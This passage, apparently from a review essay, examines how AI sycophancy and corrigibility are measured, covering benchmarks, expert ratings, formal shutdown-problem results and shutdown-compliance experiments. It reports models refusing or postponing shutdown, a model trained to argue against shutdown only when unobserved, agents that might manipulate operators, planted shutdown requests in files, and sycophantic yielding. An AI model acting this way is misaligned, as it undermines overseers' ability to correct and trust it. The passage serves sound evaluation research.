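| Implicit | Carries on without correcting an error (11) | Selects evidence that favours the user's view (16) | Lowers its standards for the user (1) | Leaves out feedback that might upset (5) |

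Most of what researchers know about sycophancy therefore concerns the café owner's profit figure, and very little of it concerns the missing rent.

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of the researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. They gave the highest average rating to a model that switches from a correct to an incorrect position after the user objects. Behaviours concerning the user's position had similar average ratings whether they were explicit (1.13) or implicit (1.20). Behaviours concerning the user as a person were rated as sycophantic when explicit (1.15 on average) but close to neutral when implicit (0.14). For example, unwarranted praise scored 1.74 and deferential language only 0.21.

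These averages hide a lot of disagreement. The reliability of one expert's ratings was 0.184, while the reliability of the whole panel's average was 0.960. Both figures come from the same data, because averaging $k$ raters raises a reliability of $r$ to

$$\frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r} = \frac{106 \times 0.184}{1 + 105 \times 0.184} \approx 0.96$$

The higher figure means that another large panel would probably rank the 24 behaviours in much the same order. The lower one means that two researchers who each build a test around their own idea of sycophancy may end up with quite different tests. Some of the disagreement could come from some experts using the scale more generously than others, but Ye and colleagues think it mostly reflects different views of what counts as sycophancy. They conclude that sycophancy is a family of behaviours.

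### Five ways of testing for it

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, had already found five operationalisations in the literature.

| Approach | What the tester does | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | Gives the user an identity and checks whether the answer shifts to suit it | May confuse sycophancy with personalisation |
| Direct questioning | Asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | Hard to tell apart from an ordinary robustness test |
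| Keyword or query misdirection | Puts misleading terms in the question | Unlike real use |
| Visual misdirection | Shows an image with text that contradicts it | Involves several phenomena at once |
| LLM-based evaluation | Has another model label or grade the answers | The judge has biases of its own |

LLM-based evaluation is a way of grading answers, so testers can combine it with any of the other approaches. Persona prompts have a serious weakness because tailoring an answer to the user can be good service, as when a vegetarian gets vegetarian recipes.

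None of the measures that Batzner and colleagues reviewed included a check of whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. For measures without such a check, they recommend a more modest name, such as "agreeableness bias". In ordinary English, a sycophant also wants to gain something from someone powerful. Most AI researchers have dropped this motive from the definition because they can't observe it.

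Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested indirectly whether models adopt a user's wrong answer to please whoever is reading. They gave four frontier models questions accompanied by a user's wrong answer. In one condition they told the model that the user would see its reply, and in the other that only a private grader would. The wrong answer swayed the models about equally in both. This is evidence against that explanation, although a habit that began as approval-seeking in training could persist without an audience.

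### Why a stubborn model scores well

The "Are you sure?" test is popular partly because it is simple. The tester asks factual questions, objects to correct answers without giving a reason, and counts how often the model changes its answer. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes a widely used version in which the objection is "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

Suppose three models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The tester then suggests to each model a wrong answer for the 60 questions it got right and the right answer for the 40 it got wrong.

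| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its mind | 0 of 60 (0%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0 points |
| Usually tells good suggestions from bad | 6 of 60 (10%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 80 points |
| Nearly always gives in | 54 of 60 (90%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 5 points |

If the tester counts only abandoned answers, the stubborn model gets a perfect score. The last column shows how well each model distinguishes right suggestions from wrong ones. The stubborn model comes last on this measure, just behind the one that nearly always gives in.

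*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) has 600 multiple-choice items in eight subject areas. Some of its prompts pressure the model by expressing doubt, citing an authority or suggesting a wrong answer. The benchmark also scores "correction selectivity", the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. Among the seven assistants tested, willingness to change an answer did not by itself imply selectivity.

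Other designs count changes from wrong to right answers as sycophancy, along with changes from right to wrong. *SycEval* reports the first kind in 43.52% of cases and the second in 14.66%, so three-quarters of the sycophancy it counts consists of changes that improved the answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the same test but focuses on the harmful changes, since the others are "not clearly an error".

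A model can, however, improve its answer without using good judgement. If a question has two options, a model that switches whenever anyone objects will correct every mistake it is challenged on. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge a change by the support available to the model at the time, rather than by whether the new answer is correct.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures this distinction with two rates. The yielding rate is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the user objects without evidence. The updating rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when it receives a relevant reference note. Averaged over four datasets, Llama 3.1 8B had a yielding rate of 70.5% and an updating rate of 60.7%, while Qwen3 8B had 17.1% and 53.7%. Qwen3 abandoned correct answers far less often than Llama but corrected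 wrong ones only slightly less often, so a general reluctance to change answers doesn't fully explain its low yielding rate.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, such training lowered Llama's rate of yielding to pressure by 32.9 points, but it also lowered its rate of updating on evidence by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on whether the evidence came as a note or as the user's own claim. An "Are you sure?" test would have measured only the drop in yielding.

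Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestions came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 rejected many correct ones.

A lack of knowledge can also look like sycophancy. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out that a model may accept a false premise because it gives in to pressure or because it lacks the relevant knowledge in the language of the prompt. To distinguish these cases, the paper proposes separately recording whether the model answers correctly without pressure and whether it keeps its position under pressure. Training a model to resist pressure would do little if it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

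### What the added words do by themselves

All these tests add text to the prompt, and extra text can lower a model's accuracy even when that text expresses no opinion. In *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy*, a LessWrong forum post, andrejfsantos (2025) measured this effect in Mistral 7B, a small model, using multiple-choice science questions.

The model's accuracy was 75% on the plain questions and 40.7% when the prompt began with "I think the answer is" and a wrong option, a drop of about 34 points that would usually be attributed to sycophancy. When the sentence was left unfinished, so that it named no option, accuracy was 74.2%, so the words "I think the answer is" had almost no effect by themselves. When the wrong option's label appeared in irrelevant sentences, including one about a shop called "Answer A", accuracy fell to 56.3%. With a neutral word in place of the label, it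 was 68.3%. The irrelevant text by itself therefore lowered accuracy by about 7 points, and repeating the label lowered it by another 12.

Subtracting the 1 point for the unfinished sentence and the 12 for repetition leaves about 22 points for sycophancy, less than two-thirds of the original figure. This assumes that the effects add together, and their sizes may differ in larger models. But the control is easy to run, and without it a tester can't tell how much of the drop is related to the user. The content of an objection also matters. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that naming an answer made models 14.1 to 49.5 points more likely to give it.

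### How much agreement is due?

Measuring undue agreement or flattery requires a standard for how much is appropriate. Researchers have based that standard on the facts, what people do, or a norm.

The facts seem to be the safest choice, but they don't determine how far a model should move when someone disagrees with it. Ye and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Atwell and colleagues to define sycophancy as shifting towards the user's position more than an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B, and that a model is 90% confident in A. A user who is right 70% of the time on such questions says B. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A against B should become

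$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 3.9$$

which is a confidence of about 79%. The model should become a little less sure and keep its answer. If its confidence falls to 50%, it has moved 40 points when only 11 were due. But if the user is a specialist who is right 95% of the time, the odds fall to about 0.47, and the model should switch to B. The phrase "Are you sure?" says nothing about how reliable the user is. A well-defined measurand would have to specify this.

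Advice about a marriage or a quarrel has no answer key, and here researchers have turned to human practice. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that people want to maintain in company. An LLM judge labels each answer 1 or 0 on whether it validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. For each of these, the score of model $m$ on a set $P$ of prompts is

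$$S_m = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(s_m(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p)\right)$$

where $s_m(p)$ is the label for the model's answer to prompt $p$ and $s_{\text{human}}(p)$ is the label for a human answer. A model that validates feelings as often as people do scores 0. For a set of prompts that has no human answers, Cheng and colleagues use a baseline of 50%, as if by chance. They also report results with a baseline of zero and leave the choice to the reader. The choice matters a great deal, as the averages for 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice show:

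| Behaviour | Models | People | Excess over people | Excess over 50% | Excess over zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates feelings | 72% | 22% | 50 points | 22 points | 72 points |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% | 63 points | 34 points | 84 points |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% | 28 points | 38 points | 88 points |

Accepting the user's framing is the mildest of the three behaviours when measured against a human baseline, but the worst against either of the other two baselines. The choice of baseline doesn't change how the models rank on any one behaviour, because each baseline subtracts the same amount from every model's rate.

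Human practice also varies. Many of ELEPHANT's human answers come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. A friend or therapist would be gentler, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum reflects mainly Western and American views. As with honesty, the standard depends on the model's social role.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a test that depends less on the forum's norms. They took 1,591 disputes in which the forum had sided with the writer and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's point of view. A model that tells both parties they were not at fault is agreeing with whoever is speaking. The models did this in 48% of cases on average, ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

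It is less clear that such a model is protecting the *user's* self-image. To try to reduce this behavior, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the dispute. GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of cases, down from 40%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rate went from 67% to 68%. The models may have guessed that the user was one of the parties. They may also side with whichever account they read, which would be poor judgment but not flattery.

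The remaining option is to define sycophancy by a norm. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer sycophantic only if the user has given a cue, the answer shifts towards that cue, and the shift damages the answer's "epistemic integrity", for instance by leaving a false premise unexamined. Warmth alone doesn't count, and neither does a change of mind in response to good evidence. This definition matches the ordinary meaning of the word better than a count of changed answers does. Most of the difficulty is in the third condition, which somebody has to judge. Li and colleagues have so far tried the rule on only 48 items.

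*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) objects that ELEPHANT can count warranted kindness as a failure. In its example, a user believes that the Earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good answer says that the Earth is round and is kind about the humiliation. *FIGS* therefore scores sycophancy and "calibrated validation" separately, over conversations in which a simulated user sends five messages. But one of its sycophancy rules also fails a model that refuses to agree with a user whose evidence is sound. Such a model is obstinate, which is close to the opposite of sycophantic, so the score really measures whether the model's judgements follow the evidence.

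According to Ye and colleagues, a California bill would add another standard by defining excessively sycophantic behaviour as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". To apply that definition, a tester would have to study what happens to users as well as what models write.

### A scale for perceived sycophancy

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, supply the human perceptions that Batzner and colleagues found missing, in the fullest psychometric study of sycophancy so far. They recruited three samples, with 877 people in all. Each participant read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated how far various statements described the chatbot. The researchers began with 30 statements and kept the eight that worked best. These form three factors:

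- *Uncritical Agreement*, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning their assumptions.
- *Obsequiousness*, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please.
- *Excitement*, meaning enthusiasm about the conversation and the user.

In the second and third samples, a general factor common to all eight statements accounted for about 70% and 61% of the variance in total scores. In the third sample, a model with three correlated factors also fitted significantly better than a one-factor model. On this evidence, perceived sycophancy is a single construct with three distinguishable parts.

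To check the scale's validity, Rehani and colleagues had people rate chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. The five-point scale clearly distinguished the two kinds, with average ratings of 4.09 for the flattering chatbots and 2.70 for the challenging ones in the second sample, and 3.94 and 2.92 in the third.

However, the same instructions may have produced much of the general factor, because they turned agreement and flattery up or down together. Ratings of the two would then correlate across the whole sample even if they were unrelated within each type of chatbot. A rough estimate from the published means and standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size, is that the difference between the chatbots would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.50 between Uncritical Agreement and Obsequiousness in the second sample, where the actual correlation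 was 0.61. In the third sample, it would produce a correlation of about 0.30, compared with an actual 0.49. Within one type of chatbot, the correlation works out at only about 0.2 to 0.3, so agreement and flattery were much less closely connected in these conversations than the overall figures suggest.

The factors also relate differently to other perceptions. People who rated a chatbot as more obsequious trusted it less (a correlation of −0.26 in the second sample), while those who rated it as more excited trusted it more (0.24). These tendencies partly cancel out in the total score, which had a correlation of only −0.08 with trust.

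Rehani and colleagues then had GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate 838 conversations, and all three easily separated the two types of chatbot. The researchers conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do. The Excitement ratings cast doubt on this, because people rated the flattering chatbots only about 0.4 points higher than the challenging ones, while the LLMs rated them 1.9 to 2.2 points higher. The LLMs may have formed one overall impression of each chatbot and applied it to every statement.

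The scale has been validated as a measure of how sycophantic a chatbot seems to an onlooker. That is a legitimate measurand, and useful to a company concerned with how its product comes across. It differs from a property of the model in two ways. First, the statements about agreement don't cover whether the user was right, so a chatbot that supports a correct user is rated more sycophantic than one that quibbles. Second, a reader can't notice what a chatbot has left out. The café owner's chatbot would get a high score for calling the plan brilliant, but anyone who hadn't checked the figures would miss its silence about the rent. Rehani and colleagues add that flattery may be less visible to the person who receives it, and their participants read only other people's conversations.

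### Separate behaviours inside the model

Researchers can also test whether sycophancy is one property or several by changing a model's internal activity and observing which behaviours change together. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) used this method to separate agreement with a user's false claims from agreement with true ones. In a test on Qwen3-30B, adjusting the direction for sycophantic agreement had 13 times as much effect on how early the model gave in as adjusting the direction for genuine agreement. Ye and colleagues report that the same research found that praise can be adjusted separately too. The paper warns against drawing conclusions about sycophancy as a whole from a single score.

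Yielding to pressure and learning from evidence are harder to separate. Ma and colleagues found that the components that drive them overlap substantially, and when Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. The internal evidence therefore doesn't match the usual meaning of "sycophancy". The term covers both praise and agreement, which are separable inside the models, and is supposed to exclude reasonable updating, which partly shares a mechanism with yielding to pressure.

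A total sycophancy score is therefore best treated as a formative index, like socioeconomic status, and whoever publishes one has to justify how much weight flattery gets relative to yielding on facts. Ye and colleagues note that *SycEval* ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic of the models it covers and ELEPHANT ranks it as the least, which is possible if the two tests measure different things. A quantity much closer to a measurand is the rate at which a model abandons correct answers to factual questions when a user of stated reliability objects without evidence. Evaluators still have to report it alongside the rate at which the model accepts good corrections, because otherwise a model that never changes its answers would score best.

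## Can corrigibility be read off a model's response to a shutdown request?

A sycophancy test can show whether a model accepts a good correction to one of its answers. Corrigibility concerns corrections to the system itself, such as retraining it, changing its goals or turning it off. Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database when the operator tells it to stop. If it stops, the operator learns that it obeyed one request during a routine job, but not whether it would have tried to avoid the request if it had expected it, or whether it would obey when more was at stake.

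### Four requirements and a smaller problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". They include at least these four requirements:

1. *Accepting correction.* The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. *No manipulation.* It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
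3. *Repair.* It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers.
4. *Preservation.* It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, sets a less demanding standard. It does not require a corrigible AI to rebuild a destroyed shutdown button, and classes doing so as "a stronger form of corrigibility".

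Soares and colleagues then studied a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how well an outcome meets the agent's goals. They wanted a utility function that would make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it built should also obey shutdown commands, and it should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. They knew of no function that met all five requirements.

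It is hard to design an agent that has no reason either to prevent or to cause a press of its shutdown button. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10 if nobody presses the button. After a press, shutting down is worth 4 and anything else is worth 0. The agent will shut down after a press, but beforehand it gains by keeping people away from the button, if it can do so with little effort. If shutting down is worth 15 instead, it gains by getting someone to press the button, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do harm on purpose to make this happen. If shutting down is worth 10, it has no reason to do either. All three agents shut down whenever someone presses the button, so we can't tell them apart by this response alone.

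### Different definitions, different verdicts

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave a narrower version of the problem in 2024. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, ties the first two requirements to stated circumstances, because different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. He is concerned with circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. His version also drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, since an agent in those circumstances perhaps ought to encourage one.

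These definitions, and a simple test of obedience, give different verdicts on the same systems:

| System | Soares and colleagues' four requirements | Thornley's version | Thorstad's version, for catastrophes | Obeys a stop request during a harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on request but builds a helper that doesn't | Fails | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Stops on request but manipulates its operator into never making one | Fails | Fails | Fails | Yes |
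| Openly encourages people to shut it down | Arguable | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| Finishes harmless tasks first but stops at once if catastrophe threatens | Fails | Fails | Passes | No |

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building systems like the third one, whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that such systems need not manipulate people to achieve that goal.

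Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, define corrigibility much more broadly, as an overriding aim of empowering designated people to guide, correct and control the system. In one of their examples, someone tells an agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, and it donates the usable cans to a food bank. They count this as a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than that person's control. They also count refusing to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust as a failure. A model trained to refuse harmful requests would therefore be less corrigible by their definition, even if it always stopped when asked.

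Their proposed tests cover shutdown, goal changes, openness about reasoning and handling of ambiguous instructions. Anyone who combined the results into one score would have to justify the weights, as with a sycophancy index.

### Situations that testers can't stage

Corrigibility is a disposition, so it covers situations that the system hasn't met, which a rate of compliance does not. Testers can't safely stage some of the most important of these situations, and they can't stage Thorstad's catastrophic circumstances at all. To find out whether a system would resist correction when it could get away with it, testers would have to give up real control or build an imitation that the system takes to be real.

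Researchers disagree about how far good behaviour in familiar situations carries over to new ones. Thorstad discusses a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that a system is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have earned it the highest reward in training. On that assumption, they can construct new situations in which most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that models learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even though it has never seen one. This is a good objection to treating all those goals as equally likely, but it doesn't show that models generalise well from routine shutdowns to ones with much higher stakes.

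Training can also produce a trait that ordinary tests miss. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to argue against its own shutdown, but only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. They tried ten ways to elicit the behaviour, with 100 answers for each. An LLM judge found the behaviour about as often in this model as in a control model without the trait.

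Kane and colleagues did separate the two models by training both further on open examples of the behaviour, while letting only 5% of the parameters change. The model with the hidden trait learned the behaviour faster. Testers using this method need to guess the trait but not what triggers it. The researchers haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The trait in this test was also a tendency to argue against shutdown, which a model could have without resisting a shutdown.

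### What the formal work proves

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) defines a goal as corrigible if making it immune to updates sent through the proper channels would never change which actions are best for the agent. An agent with such a goal has nothing to gain from avoiding updates.

Hudson also shows how to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one. Suppose that an agent must reach a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. Going straight there and ignoring requests is worth 10, taking a detour that prevents requests is worth 8, and going straight there but accepting requests is worth 5. The original goal favours ignoring requests, and if the designers forbid that, it favours the detour. The new reward for an action $a$ in state $s$ is

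$$R_C = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{accepts updates})$$

where $Q(s, a_0)$ is the action's long-run value under the original goal if the agent rejects updates, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting them. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting requests is now worth 10.1, more than any alternative. Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, the new goal is corrigible and costs nothing in performance.

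The theorem is about goals, and nobody can yet read a trained language model's goal from its weights to check whether it has this form. The definition is also all-or-nothing, because a goal is incorrigible if the agent would gain by avoiding updates in even one situation. We therefore can't use it to compare how corrigible two imperfect models are.

Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, provides a quantity that comes in degrees. The design gives an agent five separate aims and weights them so that deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects all outrank the task. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that

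$$P(\text{failure}) \le C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{control}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

$\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error in what the agent has learned to value, $\varepsilon_{\text{control}}$ is how far its choices fall short of the best ones, and $C$ shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. If $C$ is 1 and both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 5%. But $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error over all possible histories, so calculating the bound requires knowing how the agent values situations nobody has tried. Failure also includes acting without human approval, which a coding agent working alone does all the time.

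Nayebi's results on verification concern agents that an attacker may have altered. They show that no general method can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a method could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in general. For example, if an agent runs a program and violates corrigibility only if the program finishes, then deciding whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility also decides whether the program finishes.

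This doesn't rule out checking a particular agent. Nayebi also proves that checking a limited number of steps is tractable, given a complete description of the agent and its environment. Testers of language models have the weights, but they don't have a complete description of the environment where people will use the models.

Some formal properties describe an AI system together with its overseer. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's "shutdown instructability", as Nayebi summarises it, requires the system to obey and the human to order a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, so its value depends on both. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, since a system can respond to every correction and still do harm if nobody corrects it.

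Another quantity is easy to compute but measures something narrower. Thorstad describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference about how long they run. Their score for this, called neutrality, is

$$-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

where $P(l)$ is the probability that a run lasts $l$ steps. An agent that can run for two or five steps scores 1 if it chooses each half the time, and about 0.47 if it chooses the longer run 90% of the time. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up useful work, because it is often better to run for longer. The score is well defined in a small grid game, but it doesn't record whether the agent obeys anyone.

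### Asking, grading arguments and interrupting a task

Testers can ask a language model whether it would accept a shutdown, grade how it argues about a shutdown decision, or interrupt it in the middle of a task and record what it does next. Asking takes the least work but is the easiest to misread, as Wentworth (2023) argues in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*. In his example, a user types that they need to shut the model down to adjust its goals and asks whether that is all right, and the model agrees. Some readers took exchanges like this as a demonstration of corrigibility. Wentworth replies that the exchange shows only what the model says about shutdown, because the user hasn't tried to shut anything down. Someone who wanted to do that would clear the chat or stop the program on the server.

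He then describes a better test. The tester pauses an agent that plans in ordinary language and carries out its plans through software. The tester then adds an observation that the user is trying to shut the agent down, and lets it continue. If the agent plans to allow the shutdown and carries out that plan, this is evidence that the agent is corrigible, but not that every system built on the same model is.

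A common reply is that words are some evidence of conduct. In the discussion below Wentworth's post, one reader points out that someone who introduces himself as John usually is John. The strength of this evidence depends on how often models that would resist shutdown also say they would comply. Suppose that 90% of models that would comply say they would, and 80% of models that would resist say the same. If a tester initially considers both kinds equally likely, hearing "I would comply" raises the probability of compliance only from 50% to about 53%. If just 10% of the resisting models said they would comply, the probability would rise to 90%.

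Nobody has established these rates for shutdown. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions about themselves with their measured behaviour in other tests, such as whether they make forbidden tool calls, and calls their self-descriptions generic. Its individual correlations are imprecise because each rests on only 7 to 33 conditions.

Another reply is that saying and doing differ less for a language model than for a person, because a model acts only by producing text. That is true of an agent, where a program executes the commands in the model's text. But no program acts on a model's agreement to a hypothetical shutdown, because the agreement isn't a command.

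A different weakness of grading arguments is that it can penalize corrigible behavior. An agent halfway through moving a company's records may have good reason to warn that stopping now would corrupt them. If it gives the warning honestly and then stops, it has met all four of Soares and colleagues' requirements, but a judge that counts arguments against shutdown could mark it down.

### ShutdownMod

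Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran a test much like the one Wentworth described. They took a record of an agent at work, cut it off partway, inserted a shutdown request and had a model respond. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each source, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each record, making 63,000 tests in all.

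The model can stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to confirm that the request comes from the trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance. The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check, using one point in each record instead of ten. In another test without the check, they planted shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent reads. Stopping is the wrong response to these requests.

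| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | SWE-chat, with check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
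| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

The percentages are rates of non-compliance. With the signature check, Fable 5 has the lowest rate of the seven models on Terminal-Bench, but it has only the fifth lowest without the check. A definition of shutdown compliance therefore has to specify whether the model can verify who is asking. The check may not explain the whole difference, because the runs with the check also included instructions about the trusted operator and a reminder that the check was available.

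The planted requests show why a high compliance rate isn't always good. Without the check, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with about 96% of ordinary requests on Terminal-Bench but also stopped for 81% of the planted ones, a difference of only 15 points. The difference was about 74 points for Fable 5 and 78 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures are rough, because there were only 32 planted requests per model and all used the same wording. Still, they show that a compliance score has the same flaw as sycophancy tests that reward stubbornness. A model that stops for anyone, or for a line of text in a spreadsheet, would get a perfect score, although Soares and colleagues' definition concerns correction by the model's programmers.

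Four models complied in all of their roughly 3,000 SWE-chat tests. If the tests were independent, a tester could be 95% confident that a model's true rate of non-compliance was below about 0.1%. But the tests come from only 50 sessions, and if a model always behaved the same way within a session, the limit would be nearer 6%. Either limit applies only to sessions and requests of the same kind.

ShutdownMod only partly closes the gap between what a model says and what it does. It scores a command or a formal decision to stop, but the researchers block any further work on the task, and a decision to stop doesn't shut down a running process. Every shutdown request also reaches the model. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant.

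### Why a model might refuse

A refusal can come from unclear instructions, from persistence with the task or from a goal of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tests these explanations in a setting that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had introduced. The model works through maths problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will trigger a shutdown, which would prevent it from submitting its answers. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

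| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

Any action other than complying counted as non-compliance, including trying to save its results, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model resisted 93% of the time. The priority instruction also explained how to comply, which the model had sometimes misunderstood. Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the refusals better than a survival drive does, but doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

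One reader replied that the model may have recognised that avoiding shutdown helps it finish its task, but given more weight to an explicit instruction. On this view, clearer instructions suppress the reasoning in one case without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every case. A member of the team answered that a narrower version of this reasoning is enough to explain the results, in which the model avoids shutdown because of the particular task it was given. The reader saw no real difference, since the same reasoning applies to almost any task.

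Four changes to a test would help to separate the explanations, provided that the model believes what the tester tells it:

| Change to the test | Unclear instructions | Persistence with the task | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that stopping takes priority | Refusals disappear | Refusals may continue | Refusals may continue |
| Cancel the task or wait until it is finished | Refusals disappear | Refusals disappear | Refusals continue |
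| Promise that another agent will finish the task | Little change | Refusals fall | Little change |
| Threaten deletion instead of a pause | Little change | Little change | Refusals rise |

Existing results mostly favour the first two explanations. In ShutdownMod, non-compliance was lowest on all three sources of records when the request said the team had cancelled the task. When the request said the token budget was nearly used up, some models treated the order to stop as a reason to hurry. DeepSeek V4 Pro's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% early in the record to 6.1% near the end, which fits a reluctance to abandon nearly finished work.

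Doubt about who is asking also contributes to non-compliance. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and most of these came from Qwen. Such doubt can't fully explain non-compliance, since 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the agent had confirmed the signature. The stated reasons come from the models' own output, and Biyani and colleagues don't treat them as proof of motive.

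The evidence against self-preservation is weaker than Google DeepMind's 100% scores suggest. The team added the threat of replacement only to instructions that already produced full compliance, so a mild preference for survival might not have shown. Adding it to the version with 84% compliance would have been more informative, because a mild preference would more likely have lowered that rate. Gemini also sometimes treated the shutdown as possibly part of a puzzle, in which case the threat may have had little effect. Neither team tested the effect of promising that another agent would finish the task.

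The same refusal rate leads to different forecasts under each explanation. If unclear instructions cause the refusals, operators can prevent most of them with better wording. Refusals caused by persistence should become more common as agents take on longer tasks, where stopping would lose more. A model with a goal of self-preservation would also have a reason to prevent the shutdown request from being sent. To detect that, testers would have to let the agent influence whether the request is sent.

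## What does it show when two tests of the same property disagree?

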